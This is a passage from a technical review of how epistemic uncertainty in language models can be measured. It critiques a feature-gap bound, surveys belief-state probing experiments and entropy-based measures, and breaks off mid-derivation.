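The state (13, 10) is by far the most distant, yet its divergence is zero. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. A real model may have no direction that raises every score by exactly the same amount, because its vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state. But a large distance can also have almost no effect on the output when one score is already far above the other. The states (20, 0) and (30, 0) are 10 apart, and both give "Sweden" a probability so close to 1 that the divergence between them is about two billionths of a nat.

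So a small distance guarantees that the actual model predicts almost what the ideal model does, but their predictions can also be close when the distance is large. Bakman and colleagues argue that an estimate of the distance is sufficient because $2\|W\|$ is a constant and they only need to rank answers by uncertainty. That doesn't follow, since ranking answers by an upper bound on their uncertainty can give a different order from ranking them by the uncertainty itself. For example, ranking the four states by distance would make (13, 10) the most uncertain.

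### How loose the bound is, and why

The proof bounds the two terms separately, although they mostly cancel. For $h = (1, 0)$ they are 1.905 and −1.735, and the bound on each one's absolute value is 2.

The cancellation is systematic. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that the KL divergence between two softmax distributions is exactly a Bregman divergence, which is the error made by approximating a curved function with its tangent:

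$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = f(Wh) - f(Wh^*) - q\cdot(Wh - Wh^*)$$

Near the point of contact such an error grows with the square of the distance. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the output of softmax changes by at most half as much as its input. Applying this to the tangent error gives a second bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \le \tfrac14\,\|W\|^2\,\|h^*-h\|^2$$

This bound is tighter than the original whenever $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$ is below 8. For $h = (1, 0)$, it gives 1 instead of 4. It doesn't correct the ranking, though, because it still depends only on ordinary distance.

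Ordinary distance is a questionable measure. Suppose we rebuild the toy model so that it stores the first coordinate at ten times its size and $W$ divides it by ten. Every prediction stays the same, but $h^*$ is now (30, 0) and $h$ is (10, 0). The distance has grown from 2 to 20 and the bound from 4 to 40, while the divergence is still 0.17. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes this point for language models in general. Any invertible linear change to a hidden layer's coordinates changes the distances but leaves the model's behavior intact if the next layer undoes it.

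The alternative is to weight each direction by its effect on the output. For a small change $\delta$ in the hidden state, Picozzi uses

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

where the matrix $G$ records how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities. In 99 tests of small changes, across 11 models, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000. For the four rows of the table, the formula gives 0.02, 0.09, 0.81 and 0 nats. These values are too low for the larger gaps, but they are in the right order. The weighted distance would therefore be a better basis for the account than the plain one, at least where the prompt changes the hidden state only a little. It still requires $h^*$.

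### From distance to feature gaps

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final hidden state is a sum of layer outputs. Bakman and colleagues write each layer's output as a combination of feature directions $v_i$. With coefficients $\alpha_i$ for the actual model and $\beta_i$ for the ideal model, summing over all features at all layers gives

$$h^* - h = \sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha_i)\,v_i$$

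Each difference $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ is a feature gap. If a model understands a passage about Vänern poorly, its coefficient on a feature for Sweden might be 1 where the ideal model's is 3, a gap of 2.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Bakman and colleagues attributed the uncertainty to an "absence" of features, which covers only what the actual model lacks relative to the ideal one. The later word "gap" also covers excess. For example, if the actual model relies too heavily on a feature for "Nordic country with many lakes", and this pushes it towards Finland, $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ is negative for that feature.

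The equation follows from vector algebra and would hold for any set of directions that spans the space, including random ones. The linear representation hypothesis is needed only to give the directions meanings. If a direction stands for "Sweden" or "rely on the supplied document", a person can interpret the gap along it. Both runs use the same weights, so it is reasonable to expect a direction to mean the same thing in both.

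The same difference between hidden states can have many descriptions in terms of feature gaps. The paper's introduction describes the features as linearly independent, which would make the description unique, but the derivation allows more features than dimensions, as superposition would require. For example, suppose the toy model, where $h^* - h = (2, 0)$, has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A gap of 2 on the first feature alone gives (2, 0), and so does a gap of 2 on the third feature combined with −2 on the second, but these are different accounts of what the model lacks.

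Limiting the set to as many independent directions as there are dimensions makes the coefficients unique, but it may exclude features that the model uses. Sparse autoencoders favor descriptions with few active features, but Korznikov and colleagues showed in tests that sparsity doesn't guarantee finding the true features.

Individual gaps can also be large when the overall distance is zero. If the ideal model has 5 more of a feature at layer 3 and 5 less of it at layer 20, the two gaps cancel in the final state. With feature directions of length 1, the distance is at most the sum of the absolute gaps, so if every gap is small, the distance and the divergence are small too. Checking only a few features doesn't guarantee this, because there could be a large gap along a feature that wasn't checked.

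The layer sum leaves out two details of the network. The first is the initial vector that the model looks up for each token. Leaving it out is harmless when both runs predict from the same last token, because the vector cancels in the subtraction. The exception is a model that adds position information to this vector, since a longer prompt changes the last token's position.

The other is the final rescaling before the unembedding matrix, which does change the gaps. If the network divides the accumulated vector by its overall size, $\rho$ in the actual run and $\rho^*$ in the ideal run, the gap that affects the prediction is $\beta_i/\rho^* - \alpha_i/\rho$. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 2 in both runs has no gap before rescaling, but with $\rho = 1$ and $\rho^* = 2$ it has a gap of −1 afterwards. The equation still holds if the coefficients include the rescaling, but each gap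 then depends partly on the strength of all the other features.

A more serious difficulty is that when a feature should have been active but is completely inactive, which is the clearest case of missing knowledge, the estimated gap for that feature is zero. The ideal coefficients are unknown, so Bakman and colleagues, who keep just three features for their uncertainty score, assume that each ideal coefficient is a fixed multiple of the actual one, $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$. The gap then becomes $(w_i - 1)\alpha_i$, which is zero whenever $\alpha_i$ is zero.

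### What a prompt can supply

The bound compares the actual model with the prompted network. The definition of epistemic uncertainty compares it with $p^*$. The exact relation between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q) + \sum_i p^*_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The last sum obeys the same bound as before, because the proof only required the weights $q_i$ to add up to 1, and the $p^*_i$ do too. So a complete version of the result is

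$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) \le \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q) + 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

Bakman and colleagues assume $q \approx p^*$, which removes the first term on the right. That term represents the ignorance that remains under the best possible prompt.

Suppose the network never learned where Vänern is, and $s^*$ doesn't mention the lake. The network might then split its probability evenly between Sweden and Norway both with and without the prompt. The two hidden states could be almost identical, leaving almost no feature gap even though the network lacks a simple fact. The divergence from $p^*$ would still be 0.693 nats, all of it in the omitted term.

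If $s^*$ does state where the lake is, a gap appears. But $s^*$ is a single prompt for all inputs, so it would also have to state every other fact that the network lacks. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of question–answer pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This number also has a ceiling, however long the prompt is. Choosing a separate prompt for each question would avoid the problem, but then the best prompt could contain the answer, and the gap would partly measure the difference between recalling a fact and copying it.

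Two theoretical results persuade Bakman and colleagues that prompting is powerful enough for $q$ to approximate $p^*$. Neither result establishes this.

The first treats a prompt as a kind of fine-tuning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer block that reads some context gives the same output as a block that doesn't read it but has slightly different feed-forward weights. The paper derives this change explicitly as a rank-one matrix, which responds to a single direction of the input and is different for each token the block processes. Every context therefore has the effect of some change to the weights. The approximation needs the converse, that for every useful change to the weights there is a context with the same effect, including the changes that further training on new facts would make.

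The second result is that prompting is Turing-complete. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a transformer that can compute any computable function if its prompt contains a suitable program. The theorem applies to this specially built network, which performs exact arithmetic, and doesn't carry over to a network that learned its weights from text. The constructed network also writes out intermediate steps before it answers, whereas the feature-gap bound applies to predicting a single next token. Finally, the ability to compute any function doesn't supply a missing fact, such as which country a lake is in, if the program doesn't contain that information.

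*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which an optimal prompt exists. It views a well-trained network as a Bayesian predictor that infers from the text so far which of its training tasks it is performing. A prompt can then make the network optimal for any single training task. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behavior unlike any in training.

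Genewein and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. A tuned prompt made the networks predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 almost perfectly, but no prompt worked for a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. A prompt of mostly tails suggests a bias near 0.2, and a balanced prompt suggests one near 0.5, but no series of flips suggests that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 and nothing in between. Even prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens failed, while changing the weights succeeded. Language is much richer than coin flips, and Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell what counts as a new task for a frontier model. Still, the failure on the mixture suggests that a single prompt may also fail when it has to work for every input.

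*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. If prompts can carry only limited information about which of many distinct tasks the user wants, some KL divergence remains even with unlimited training data.

Some direct evidence also comes from larger models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) compared six ways of choosing a prompt on difficult exam problems where the model mainly lacked knowledge. With each method, the model solved two or three of 30 held-out problems. One automatic method found sensible rules, such as conventions for writing chemical structures as text, but these didn't improve its results on new problems. This is what one would expect if prompts mostly draw out knowledge that the weights already contain, though a test with 30 problems could easily miss a small benefit, and a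 prompt found by search may be far from the best possible.

### Differences that are not missing knowledge

Even if $q$ matched $p^*$ exactly, part of the distance between $h^*$ and $h$ would not come from missing knowledge. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state at the last token. They found no two prompts with matching states in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions.

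Putting $s^*$ in front of a question therefore changes the hidden state even when the model already answers perfectly. The difference will include traces of the prompt itself, such as its language, length and tone. Nikolaou and colleagues don't show that these traces are large, but the bound doesn't separate them from missing knowledge. Weighting directions by their effect on the output would help, because traces that don't affect the next token would then count for little.

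Another problem is that $s^*$ is the best prompt on average and may be a poor one for a particular question. An instruction to distrust common beliefs, for example, could improve most answers about popular myths but spoil an answer that is both common and true. The feature gap on such a question would be counted as epistemic uncertainty, even though the actual model is closer to $p^*$ than the "ideal" one.

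The bound also applies to each token separately, with both models continuing the same text. If the actual model has already written "Fin", the ideal model will probably also predict "land" to complete the word. The important gap is at the token where the two models' predictions diverge, and averaging over a long answer can dilute it.

### The part of the account that holds

Bakman and colleagues say that everything up to the choice of features applies to any language task, including factual questions, mathematics and coding. The algebra does apply this broadly, because it requires only a softmax output, an unembedding matrix shared by both runs, and hidden states that can be written as sums.

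The prompted network probably approximates $p^*$ best on questions about a document the user has supplied, which is the setting Bakman and colleagues chose for their experiments. There the facts are already in the input, and the model's errors often come from misreading or ignoring the document, which better instructions could plausibly correct. For a question asked without a document, the missing fact may be nowhere in the network, and the term $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)$ could account for most of the uncertainty.

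The account becomes more useful if it uses a specific prompt instead of the best possible one. Let $s$ be a sentence stating that Vänern is in Sweden. A researcher can run the model with and without $s$ and subtract the hidden states to find the directions in which they differ. Relative to $s$, "the model doesn't know where Vänern is" then means that adding $s$ would move the hidden state along those directions, and that this move would change the prediction. Comparing the result with the effect of an equally long but irrelevant sentence would show how much of the move is due to the information and how much to the extra text.

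## Experiments in which the missing information is controlled

Nobody can observe $p^*$ for ordinary text, but researchers who generate the data themselves can choose what to hide from the model. They can then work out the correct distribution, or at least tell which of two prompts should leave the model less certain.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes. These processes move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step, and the model is given only the tokens. One of their example processes repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever, as in 010011010. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next.

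Bayes' rule determines how each token should change the reader's probabilities. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the current probability of each hidden state, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the token $x$, the new probabilities are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes them add up to 1. Researchers call $\eta$ a belief state.

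Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position and sees a 1. This was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or the random bit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. A reader who had seen 0 and then 1 would know that the random bit comes next. The next token has an entropy of 0.693 nats in both cases, but the belief states differ. After "10" the reader doesn't know the position, while after "01" the reader knows it and is uncertain only because the next bit is random.

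The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the correct beliefs for this process form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the model's final hidden states, each consisting of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artifact of the fitting.

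In that process, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry much the same information, so the regression could have been picking up the model's prediction. Results from a second process rule this out. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

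The regression recovered these beliefs only from the hidden states of all layers together, not from the final layer alone. A network can drop a distinction before the final layer if the next token doesn't depend on it. A measure based on the final hidden state, such as the distance in the feature-gap bound, can therefore miss uncertainty that would matter later in the text.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs it encodes. Good prediction also does not require a linear encoding, since a transformer built by hand predicts the second process perfectly without one.

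### From toy processes to language models

These processes had at most five hidden states, and real text depends on far more. Tracking every combination of five three-state factors takes 242 dimensions ($3^5 - 1$), but tracking each factor separately takes only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such factors and found that the activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each factor. If language models work the same way, uncertainty about a lake's country and uncertainty about a speaker's mood may have no direction in common, and any general "uncertainty" feature would have to exist in addition to these separate representations.

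*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while software steered it along one of eight directions, switching to a neighboring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea had the language model's probabilities under each direction, and so could compute the exact posterior over the eight. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A linear map from the new model's hidden states to the posterior had an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognizing the current direction in the text, and little from learning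 how directions follow one another.

Models trained on ordinary text can also infer hidden quantities from a prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. When the distribution's mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean followed quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

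The hidden states for different means lay along a curve. Steering the states in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 moved them off the curve, and at a mean of 500 the model predicted far too wide a spread. In steering experiments, a direction can therefore raise the entropy of the output without representing uncertainty.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for a single axis of uncertainty in pretrained models. Their prompts contained up to eight words labeled positive or negative, and a simple statistical model gave the exact posterior. In four models, the main axis of variation in the last layer had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the posterior's entropy. In a fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the correlation was 0.03. Entropy falls as examples accumulate, so an axis that only tracked the number of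 examples would correlate with it too. Shuffling the labels kept that number the same but left little or no movement along the axis, which is evidence against that explanation. Removing the axis from one model did not damage its calibration in proportion, so the model apparently doesn't depend on the axis.

The researchers in these tests knew what to look for, but Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief states without knowing the hidden variables. In five of 13 candidate groups of features, a mixture of the features predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also did well in steering tests, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The candidates seem to concern things like grammatical person and formality, not facts about the world.

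### A hidden code and unreliable answers

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, designed a task with a posterior simple enough to compute by hand. The hidden code is 19, 44, 90 or 93, with equal probability. The model receives answers to three yes/no questions about it, and each answer is true with probability 0.8. Suppose the answers are that the code is even, that it is above 58 and that it is not above 91. Each code gets a factor of 0.8 for every answer that is true of it and 0.2 for every answer that is false:

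| Code | "Even" | "Above 58" | "Not above 91" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 44 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.182 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.727 |
| 93 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

The products sum to 0.704, and dividing each product by this sum gives the posterior. Its entropy is 0.82 nats, down from 1.39 before any answers. If the third answer were "above 91" instead, 90 and 93 would tie at 0.43 each and the entropy would be 1.06. The average over the test examples was 0.98.

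The language model, GPT-2 small, had fixed weights, and its input did not include the three answers when it had to name the code. Information from those answers could reach it only through an added memory, which adjusted the network's computation. Haq compared two memory designs. The deterministic memory was one vector of 16 numbers, which changed after each answer. The stochastic memory was four such vectors, each with a weight, and the model's prediction was the weighted average of the predictions made with each vector.

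The average KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.009 nats for the stochastic memory's predictions and 0.042 for the deterministic memory's. Equal probabilities for all four codes would have given 0.411. Both memories chose a code with the highest posterior probability almost every time, so their accuracy was nearly the same. The deterministic memory's probabilities were somewhat too extreme.

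The two designs stored the uncertainty in different places. In the stochastic memory, each of the four vectors made GPT-2 nearly certain of a different code, and the answers mainly changed the vectors' weights. Reversing every answer moved these vectors by at most 0.56, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 for the deterministic vector. A probe on any one of the four would therefore indicate near certainty, even when the memory as a whole was undecided. If the four vectors count as four plausible models, most of the stochastic memory's uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information, and none of the deterministic memory's is, although both approximate the same posterior.

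Both memories were trained with the exact posterior as a target, so the experiment shows that they can represent it, but not that they would learn it without that target. In preliminary tests with differently worded evidence, a stochastic memory trained without the target had a divergence of 0.197 nats, compared with 0.469 for equal probabilities. Adding the target reduced the memory's divergence to 0.108 nats. The task also favors the stochastic design, which has exactly one vector per code.

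### Removing a document by degrees

With real documents, researchers can't compute the posterior, but they can remove part of the text and check whether uncertainty rises. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) used 400 passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short texts, and one question about each passage. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times in each of five conditions: given the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of its characters, or none of it.

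Van Buuren compared the entropy of the ten answers with the share of them that gave the most common answer. The paper calls this share confidence, although the model never stated how confident it was. If five answers are the same and the other five share a different answer, confidence is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the other five all differ from one another, confidence is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.50 nats.

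Average entropy rose steadily as more of the passage was removed, and was about 80% lower with the full passage than without it. Confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 while confidence was still 0.52. The rise in entropy in this subset is partly due to how van Buuren selected the questions, which had high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. Across all 400 questions, entropy predicted accuracy only modestly better than confidence did. With half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variance in accuracy, and confidence explained 19%.

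For about 10% of the questions, the model without the passage gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, with an entropy close to zero. For example, it answered "Asian Football Confederation" when asked what AFC stands for, but the passage was about the American Football Conference. Van Buuren calls such cases biased, but this one looks more like an ambiguous question, since the model's answer is also a correct expansion of AFC.

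The share of missing characters is a rough guide to the share of missing information. If the answer is in the first sentence, removing the second half of the passage may not remove anything needed to answer the question. Uncertainty also shouldn't rise on questions the model could answer without the passage, which made up at least 13.5% of the total.

This study examines only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states differ when text is missing. Recording the hidden states at each level would be one way to measure feature gaps directly.

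### Uncertainty about the input and uncertainty about one's own knowledge

Shai, Marzen and colleagues distinguish learning how a process works, which happens in training, from inferring the process's current state from the tokens seen so far. Even a model that has learned the process perfectly is uncertain about the position after "10". This uncertainty is aleatoric by the definition based on $p^*$ but epistemic by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition, because another token would reduce it.

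Conversely, suppose a model does the hidden-code task with flawless arithmetic but has wrongly learned that answers are true with probability 0.95. For the three answers in the table, it gives 90 a probability of 0.945 instead of 0.727. The entropy of its belief is 0.23 nats instead of 0.82, and the divergence from the correct posterior is 0.30. A probe could recover the model's belief perfectly without revealing the error, because the error is in the rule that produced the belief.

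In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers to infer random one-to-one mappings between 20 symbols from examples. The entropy of the predictions differed from the correct value by only about 0.002 nats on average, and the internal vectors lay along a curve ordered by that entropy. They state explicitly that the posterior is over the hidden variables of the task, not over the network's weights.

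Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used approximate Bayesian techniques to estimate uncertainty over the weights of transformers learning modular arithmetic. This uncertainty dropped sharply when the models went from memorizing to solving new problems. The estimate is based on many possible settings of the weights, so it doesn't show that a single network's activations carry the same information.

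A single network could still learn to represent when it lacks a fact, because spreading its probability over more answers when a lake is obscure would help it predict text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers' internal states were mixtures of learned task vectors on tasks from training, but occupied a nearly perpendicular subspace on new tasks. A probe could in principle use this difference to detect that a task is new. However, a question about an unfamiliar lake is not a new task, because it has the same form as questions about lakes the model knows and only the fact is missing.

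## Comparing hidden states with a stand-in for the true distribution

Ordinary text has no known $p^*$, so testing hidden states on it requires a substitute. Ahdritz and colleagues used the predictions of a much larger language model. Tomov and colleagues counted how often each possible answer appears in a large body of text. The two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about what hidden states contain.

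### A larger model's confidence as the label

Suppose a small model is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of", and a much larger model is almost certain. The answer was evidently knowable, so Ahdritz and colleagues count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model is just as unsure, they put the token in a second class, which is supposed to represent aleatoric uncertainty. They ran both models over the same text and sorted the tokens as follows:

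1. Keep the tokens where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and eight have 3.
2. Label a token epistemic if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits.
3. Put it in the second class if the large model's entropy is within 0.1 bits of the small model's.
4. Discard everything in between.
5. For each preceding token, discard examples at random until both classes are equally common.

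The narrow band in the first step matters because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. Without it, a probe could succeed by reading off the small model's own entropy. The last step removes another shortcut, which is to predict entropy from the current token alone. For example, a probe could learn that periods precede high entropy, since almost anything can follow a period.

The rule compares entropies, although the definition based on $p^*$ uses a KL divergence. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, derive a relation that helps to justify this. If a model is fully calibrated, then on average

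$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p^*)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)]$$

so subtracting the reference's entropy from the model's leaves the epistemic part. This holds only for averages. If the small model splits its probability between Norway and Denmark while the large one splits it between Sweden and Finland, their entropies are equal and the rule finds no epistemic uncertainty, even though the two models disagree completely.

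The rule also excludes confident errors. A small model that is nearly certain of "Finland" has an entropy far below 2 bits, so the token is left out of the data.

### What the probes could predict

A probe's input was the small model's hidden state at the position where it predicts the next token. The best states usually came from the middle of the network, such as layer 16 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early model family from Meta. The training text was about 65,800 Wikipedia articles created after LLaMA's training data ended, because the method fails if the large model has memorized the text. Ahdritz and colleagues then tested the probes on new Wikipedia articles and, without retraining, on three very different kinds of text. The AUROCs of the linear probes were:

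| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament, several languages | Stack Exchange forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

On Wikipedia, the small model's entropy alone scored 0.54 to 0.59. Retraining the small model's last layer to imitate the large model raised the score to between 0.63 and 0.75, still well below the probes' scores. The labels don't depend much on the choice of large model. A linear probe on the last layer, trained on labels from the 30B model, scored 0.90 on that model's labels and 0.87 on the 65B model's.

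These scores are high, but the task is artificially easy because the rule discards every token on which the large model is moderately unsure. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept those tokens and divided the classes at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to between 0.80 and 0.85. Real text is harder still, because tokens on which only the small model is unsure are rare. On unbalanced Wikipedia text, a nonlinear probe that estimated the large model's entropy found 14% of the tokens where that entropy was below 1 bit, and 70% of its flags were correct. Giving the rare tokens more weight in training raised the share found to 27% but lowered the share of correct flags to 49%.

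The main evidence that the probes detect something general is that they transfer to other kinds of text. A high score on Wikipedia isn't enough, because a probe can do very well on one kind of text by using cues that help little on another. When Pythia had completed 9,000 of its 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on its last layer scored 0.91 on Wikipedia but only 0.57 on code. For the finished model, the scores were 0.86 and 0.75.

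Successful transfer does not establish what the probe detects. Ahdritz and colleagues found that even at layer 1 of Pythia 1.4B, the hidden states contained enough information to distinguish the classes. They consider the layer 1 result a loose upper limit on what a probe could achieve from shallow cues in the text, since the model has done little processing by that point. Many such cues could work in several domains. For example, there is often only one right continuation after a first name or in the middle of a technical term, and a network could represent this without representing whether it knows that continuation.

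### Giving the model a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model and no training. It relies on the idea that a model should copy an answer from an earlier passage more readily when only one answer can be right.

Their illustration again uses Vänern. Suppose the small model gives "Sweden" and "Norway" a probability of 0.4 each and "Europe" 0.2, so the entropy is 1.05 nats. For each candidate, the method then puts a copy of the sentence, completed with that candidate, in front of the original as a hint. With "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway" as the hint, the probability of "Norway" might rise to 0.9, leaving 0.05 for each of the others and an entropy of 0.39 nats. The score is the lowest entropy that any hint produces, whether or not the hint is true, and a low score suggests epistemic uncertainty.

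A small transformer can learn this behavior. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one on artificial questions that began with a bit indicating whether the answer was fixed or random. When the model didn't know the answer to a fixed question, it copied the answer from a hint, but on random questions it ignored the hint. Unlike these artificial questions, ordinary language doesn't explicitly mark which kind of question is being asked.

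With LLaMA 7B on real text, the method's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. It was only 0.61 when the 30B model was used as the small model. The method failed on Pythia, scoring 0.53 and 0.54 on Wikipedia, because Pythia tends to repeat earlier text. Even with LLaMA, removing the marker that separates the hint from the question reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, so the method partly measures how a model treats repeated documents.

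### When the larger model doesn't know either

The second class contains more than aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues call it "a catch-all bin" because it also includes tokens where both models lack the relevant knowledge, and tokens where lack of knowledge is mixed with real variety in what could come next. In one of their examples, a biography opens with a man's date of birth and breaks off just after the start of what looks like his date of death. The rest of the date is a matter of fact, but the large model's prediction was also uncertain, so the rule classed the uncertainty as aleatoric.

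A probe trained on these labels therefore learns to treat some ignorance as variety, especially for obscure facts that even large models lack. The labels identify only some of the gaps in the small model's knowledge, the ones a larger model would fill.

Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest how large this problem is in newer models. One of their stand-ins, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 0.395 nats per byte on web text from August 2026. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334 on the same text, so at least 15% of the stand-in's loss was reducible. The reducible share was probably larger for LLaMA 65B, which is older and weaker.

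Memorization causes the opposite error. In a Wikipedia passage about Robert Oppenheimer, the large LLaMA model was more certain than the small one about the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, which is a clear case of the small model lacking knowledge. But the large model was also more certain about the words of a quotation that seems to have been in its training data. Someone who had not read the quotation could not have predicted its exact wording, however much they knew about physics.

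### Counting facts in a corpus

Tomov and colleagues estimate $p^*$ from how often each answer appears in text, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a larger model's knowledge. They began with MAQA and AmbigQA, two collections of questions with several acceptable answers, and had a language model rewrite each question to ask for a single answer. They then searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the question's main keyword and one of its answers. A second language model checked whether each passage stated the fact, since a text can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company.

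This produced two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. The average entropy of $p^*$ is 1.11 nats in MAQA\* and 0.64 in AmbigQA\*. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, and using them instead barely changed the results for measures based on a model's output.

One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The estimated $p^*$ gives heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. A model that gives each a probability of one third has a KL divergence of only about 0.004 nats from this distribution. If heat were the only right answer, the same prediction would have the same entropy, but its KL divergence would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats.

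### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Most tests of uncertainty measures use questions with a single right answer. For these questions, as in the lake example, the epistemic part is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that explain why entropy does well on such tests.

The first theorem says that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If a distribution is spread out, no answer can have a very high probability, and this includes the right one. Take the model that gives Sweden 0.50, Norway 0.45 and Finland 0.05, with an entropy of 0.856 nats. No distribution over three answers with that entropy can give any answer more than about 0.675. The epistemic uncertainty must therefore be at least $-\ln 0.675$, or 0.39 nats, whichever country is right. (It is actually 0.69.)

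Low entropy can't offer a similar guarantee, because a model may be confident and wrong. But a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Let $\delta$ be an entropy threshold, $\gamma$ the lowest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, and $\bar L$ the average loss. The second theorem states that

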